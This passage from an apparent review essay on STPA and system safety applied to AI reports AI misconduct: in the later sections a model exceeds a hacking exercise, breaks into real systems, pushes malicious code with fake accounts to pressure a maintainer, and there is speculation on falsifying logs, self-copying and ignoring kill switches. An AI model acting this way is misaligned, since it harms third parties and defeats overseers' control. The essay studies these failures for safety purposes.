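| Method | Share of all the requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time in minutes |
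|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 |

STPA did best, but its lead over FMEA is smaller than it looks. The students using STPA wrote about 36 per cent more requirements than those using FMEA and took about 23 per cent longer. The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, so they compare how much each method produced, not what proportion of the necessary requirements it found. The types in the second column came partly from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so each method had only three lists, all by beginners.

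Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite only one other comparison between STPA and these older methods. It is by Leveson and her collaborators, who applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had missed, especially those involving software, human behaviour and operations. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner are not entirely independent either, since they published an STPA-based method for software with Leveson in the same year, in *A Comprehensive Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems Based on STPA* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson, 2015).

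*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a test of STPA for the US Federal Aviation Administration. About 20 experts from American, European and Brazilian aviation regulators, NASA and the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessments. The organisers then showed them safety problems that had emerged once the systems were in use. The experts had found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. Most also believed that STPA would have caught the faults in the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods.

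The flaws are stronger evidence than the opinions, since everyone in the project knew about the 737 MAX accidents. But no second group of experts re-examined the same systems with the standard methods, and any fresh review might have found flaws. The project also did not try STPA on a full certification. John Thomas, the project's lead author, also worked on Google's trial.

### What an analysis can miss

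STPA's results depend heavily on who does the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team needs a qualified facilitator, usually someone with years of experience on large STPA projects. Google found it very hard to teach its engineers to draw a useful control structure with the right amount of detail. Even highly educated and experienced engineers can struggle with STPA. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project where such engineers spent several years applying it to an important information system. The work was not producing the expected results, and an auditor had to help decide whether to continue, change course or pause. Many published STPA analyses are incomplete and have had no independent check.

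STPA also gives no probabilities, so a team with hundreds of scenarios must use its judgement to decide which to fix first. Mylius defends this by arguing that there is little data for calculating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. A team can at least start with the scenarios that lead to the worst losses.

The four questions cover the ways a given command can be unsafe, but they apply only to commands that somebody has put in the diagram. The method, which Falzone and Sloss call comprehensive, can therefore miss hazards. In the invented example, the analysis starts with the decision to release a model to the public. If the model could do harm while only the lab's employees were using it, questions about "approve release" would not reveal that. Leveson accepts in *Safety-III* that the completeness of any hazard analysis depends on how well its assumptions about the causes of accidents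 fit the system. Some users do not aim for a complete analysis. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a staff training programme that took about 50 hours, and calls the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

Official bodies have nevertheless begun to adopt STPA. ICAO published guidance on it in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* in January 2024, and the engineering body SAE issued a standard for it in 2025. In *Safety-III*, Leveson says the systems approach has significantly reduced accident rates, particularly in aviation. But STPA alone can't explain aviation's improvement, because Leveson also describes a much older tradition of safety engineering behind it, and Thomas and Van Houdt say industry has used STPA for only 10 to 20 years.

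Finding more hazards reduces accidents only if some of those hazards would have led to an accident and somebody acts on them. None of these studies compares accident rates between organisations that use STPA and similar organisations that do not. Leveson and colleagues criticised HRO research for a similar gap in its evidence.

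## The systems approach applied to AI

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's argument to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The paper takes seven lessons from her book *Engineering a Safer World* and works out what each would mean for AI. Two of them are that neither highly reliable components nor highly reliable software makes a system safe, so developers should look for hazards in the whole system, including the companies and cloud services that the software depends on. Two more concern how people explain and measure danger. Dobbe prefers to explain it through constraints on a system rather than chains of events, and distrusts safety claims based on low probabilities, because training a model to make bad outputs rare does not rule them out. The other three are that operators' errors come from the conditions they work in, that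 systems drift towards higher risk unless somebody watches for it, and that blame stops people learning what went wrong.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates the lesson about operators. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Most journalists focused on the driver. The official investigators named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers, and inadequate measures against the complacency that automation encourages.

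Dobbe's most serious case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Officials used a system that sorted people by risk and discriminated by ethnicity and income. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes, and there were suicides. Dobbe checks the system against the four things any controller needs. The system could act, because officials based decisions on its output. But its inputs were illegitimate, its goals included no safeguards, and nothing in it represented what a false accusation does to a family.

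Dobbe calls all four conditions together the "process model", which is broader than Leveson's usage, but the last gap is a missing process model in her sense too. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included the harm to families, they would have seen the need to rule out unjustified accusations and to give people a proper way to contest them. This assumes the officials did not know about the harm. If they knew but cared more about catching fraud, the fault was in the goal, and a more accurate model would not have corrected it.

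### From reliable organisations to reliable models

Leveson first used the claim that reliability is not safety to object to HRO theory, a theory of organisations. Dobbe's chapter does not discuss HRO theory, but it uses her claim to criticise AI safety research that concentrates on the model, meaning its objective, data and parameters. For example, even if engineers remove the bias from a model that predicts crime, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next model.

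In January 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) accuses them of confusing safety with model reliability. They wrote that no current method could reliably stop models from behaving in overtly unsafe ways. Dobbe replies that a very accurate face recognition system can be dangerous because a malicious user can rely on it to persecute people. Weather models, by contrast, are often wrong without making flying unsafe, because airlines update the forecasts with fresh measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

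Part of this objection is the old dispute over words, since "reliably" preventing unsafe behaviour means preventing it consistently. Dobbe's objection to the report's glossary is stronger. The glossary defines a system as AI models plus other components, such as content filters and user interfaces, which leaves out the users. It defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, but whether an output is harmful often depends on who receives it and what they do next.

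Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Software has no physical limits to keep it simple, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should or should not do. Nobody can judge the safety of software without knowing where people will use it, and a general-purpose model has no particular setting. This is a good reason to doubt any developer who declares a model safe for every use, but it does not show that every use is unsafe. Some constraints also apply almost everywhere. For example, a lab does not need to know who its customers will be to refuse to release a model that helps people attack hospitals. Dobbe's practical advice is more modest, suggesting that where safety is critical, it may make more sense to build simpler models that engineers can analyse.

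### Trying STPA on AI systems

Dobbe had meanwhile applied STPA to real systems with Rismani and Moon of McGill University. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes their work on a statistical model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system in Canada that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The three researchers turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE.

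The four steps of STPA still worked, with some changes. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about the harms of AI, so the losses in PHASE include loss of privacy and creativity as well as death and injury. The list for the sepsis model also includes wasted time and damage to a doctor's reputation. An analyst who lists these alongside the death of a baby has to rank them, or lose Leveson's distinction between a system's mission and the constraints on it.

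Roles in the control diagram can also change. The sepsis model only advises the doctor, who makes the final decision. But if a hospital requires doctors to use the model, the model constrains their decisions and in effect becomes a controller. An analyst who drew it only as an adviser would miss the danger of a false alarm that a doctor feels unable to overrule.

PHASE also adds scenarios in which the AI itself changes, as when developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it, and the old safeguards no longer fit. According to Rismani and colleagues, traditional STPA does not usually consider this because it deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed. Leveson describes a similar decay at Bhopal, but there the safeguards weakened while the technology stayed much the same.

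The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The work shows that an analyst can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI, but not that STPA finds more hazards than another method would.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. In STAMP, people have lost control of a system when it no longer stays within its safety constraints. Barrett and colleagues go through each part of a control loop and ask which features of AI could make that part fail. For instance, an AI might process information much faster than its human supervisor, or regulators might be too slow to tell the supervisor what limits to enforce. An AI with goals its designers did not intend might obey a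 kill switch only when obeying did not interfere with those goals.

The analysis covered only a simple case, in which people supervise a working system that contains AI. It left out how managers and regulators control those people, collusion between AI agents, and humans who try to subvert the controls. These are large omissions, since STAMP's main attraction is that it covers the organisation as well as the machine.

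Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. In its favour, they argue that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands that is collectively much more intelligent than the executive, and that people can be as deceptive and hard to read as AI. They concede that AI might deceive faster and on a larger scale than people can. If an analysis found no workable way to control a proposed system, that would at least be a reason not to build it. They did not compare their framework with any other, but they cite Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI system and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

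### Using system safety and HRO practices together

Some writers on AI combine Leveson's approach with HRO practices. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use system safety as their framework. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They criticise AI developers for treating good benchmark results as proof of safety. But they also recommend HRO practices: treating small irregularities as warnings, valuing maintenance, rehearsing for failures, and investigating failures without looking for someone to blame. They even accept redundancy, provided the organisation watches for the new risks that redundancy creates.

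They avoid much of Leveson's objection by expecting less from these practices. A company cannot adopt a safety culture ready-made. An employee who is free to raise a concern may still change nothing unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such concerns as decisive. For example, NASA launched Challenger in the cold despite repeated warnings from engineers.

Kroll and colleagues' best software example is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can usually overrule the engineers, but the process is designed to discourage this. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that site reliability engineers accept "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineers try to avoid certain losses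 entirely. Companies also have their own reasons to avoid downtime, but less reason to hold back when the harm falls on other people. For those cases, Kroll and colleagues look to regulation and other outside pressure.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

One way to test Dobbe's claim is to keep the model the same and change the system around it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 patients had sepsis and the budget covered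 treatment for only 14.

The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal, and the teams usually gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. With Opus 4.1 the gap was about 5 points. On the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Tests of a single agent would not have predicted these results.

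Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer failures, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Leveson describes the same fault in people who share control of a process. The table compares several arrangements with the ordinary team across all five models. Its last column estimates how much of each gain came from testing more and finding and fixing more failures.

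| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain from testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The manager wrote the document, which set out safety requirements, before dividing up the work. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably across models, and the lead alone had uneven results. Adding reviewers did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close it either.

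This is some evidence against the HRO advice to spread responsibility widely, although AI agents may not respond to such instructions the way people do. The study is also limited because diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well in the news task, all the models came from one company, and the study used whatever a single agent chose to do as its standard of safety.

The opposite test keeps the system the same and changes the model. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led to such a test. The institute had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in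 AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

Many of the causes lay outside the model. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its publicly released models were off. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and had wrongly assumed that a model with alignment training would avoid manipulating people without being told to. In STAMP's terms, the testers had a faulty process model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases with a simpler cause. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration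 error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems.

The model mattered too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the institute's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so a more accurate picture of the situation might not have stopped it. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

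According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or more aware of being tested. If training was the reason, developers made the same system safer by changing only the model, so safety depends partly on the model. If the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

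Leveson's theory is consistent with either result, because a system's safety depends on both how its components behave and how they fit together. Dobbe's more careful statement that training a model cannot by itself justify a claim of safety is also consistent with either result. The UK AISI investigators make a similar point about their own work when they say that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

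The incident also shows a difficulty with control diagrams, which is that an AI, unlike a valve, can act on the people and institutions meant to control it. Mythos 5 tried to manipulate the person who decided what code the project would accept. An AI could also falsify the logs its overseers rely on, copy itself to unmonitored computers, or spread propaganda against regulation. Oversight could weaken even without a hostile act, since a lab that automates its research has fewer employees who might notice and report a problem. The problem is not entirely new, since companies have long lobbied their regulators, but an analyst of AI has to treat the system under control as a possible opponent, as a security engineer would.

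### How well AI labs fit the HRO conditions

Dietterich and others recommend HRO practices for AI, but researchers observed those practices in organizations where the technology was well understood and changed slowly, and where safety seldom competed with other goals.

AI labs differ from high reliability organisations (HROs) in how poorly they understand their own systems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models has moved from trying to understand them fully towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. It did so partly because it worries that people will become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning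 of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Schulman answered Leveson that HROs need only recognise where their knowledge ends and stop there. A lab that applied this rule as strictly as a nuclear plant does could hardly run its models.

The technology also changes quickly. The institute published its first report on Mythos 5 in August 2026, and by early December Lindsey was discussing Mythos 5.2. Experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next, as the sepsis task showed.

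On competing goals, Kroll and colleagues describe an industry with rapid product cycles, talk of an "AI race", and safety reviews without veto power. Individual labs may differ from this general picture, but even organisations without competitors can give way to such pressure. Kroll and colleagues say the US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion, which they count as part of its SUBSAFE programme, after cutting safety-critical work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner.

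Unlike an airline with planes in the air, a lab can stop training a model without putting anyone in immediate danger, so it could be as ready to shut down as nuclear operators are. The main obstacle is that the lab would fall behind its competitors. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already depend on would be harder.

### Adoption by late 2026

Official bodies have taken some interest in system safety. The International AI Safety Report defined the approach and pointed to the need for it, but Dobbe notes that the executive summary and recommendations left it out. Dobbe also criticised the drafting process for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI for splitting technical and non-technical measures between separate working groups, since many hazards come from how the two interact. The UK institute started from one of Leveson's control diagrams when it modelled loss of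 control in 2024. After the 2026 incident it stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests and improved its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems. A STAMP analysis would probably have led to the same recommendations.

There is little public evidence that any AI lab uses STPA to decide how to train or release its models. Google's published trials dealt with the software that runs its services. Labs do investigate their accidents. After the four break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and missed a group that had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million and found no other cases as serious. Analysts using STPA would start before the accident, by asking who was responsible for keeping the tests off the internet and how that person would know if the connection was open.
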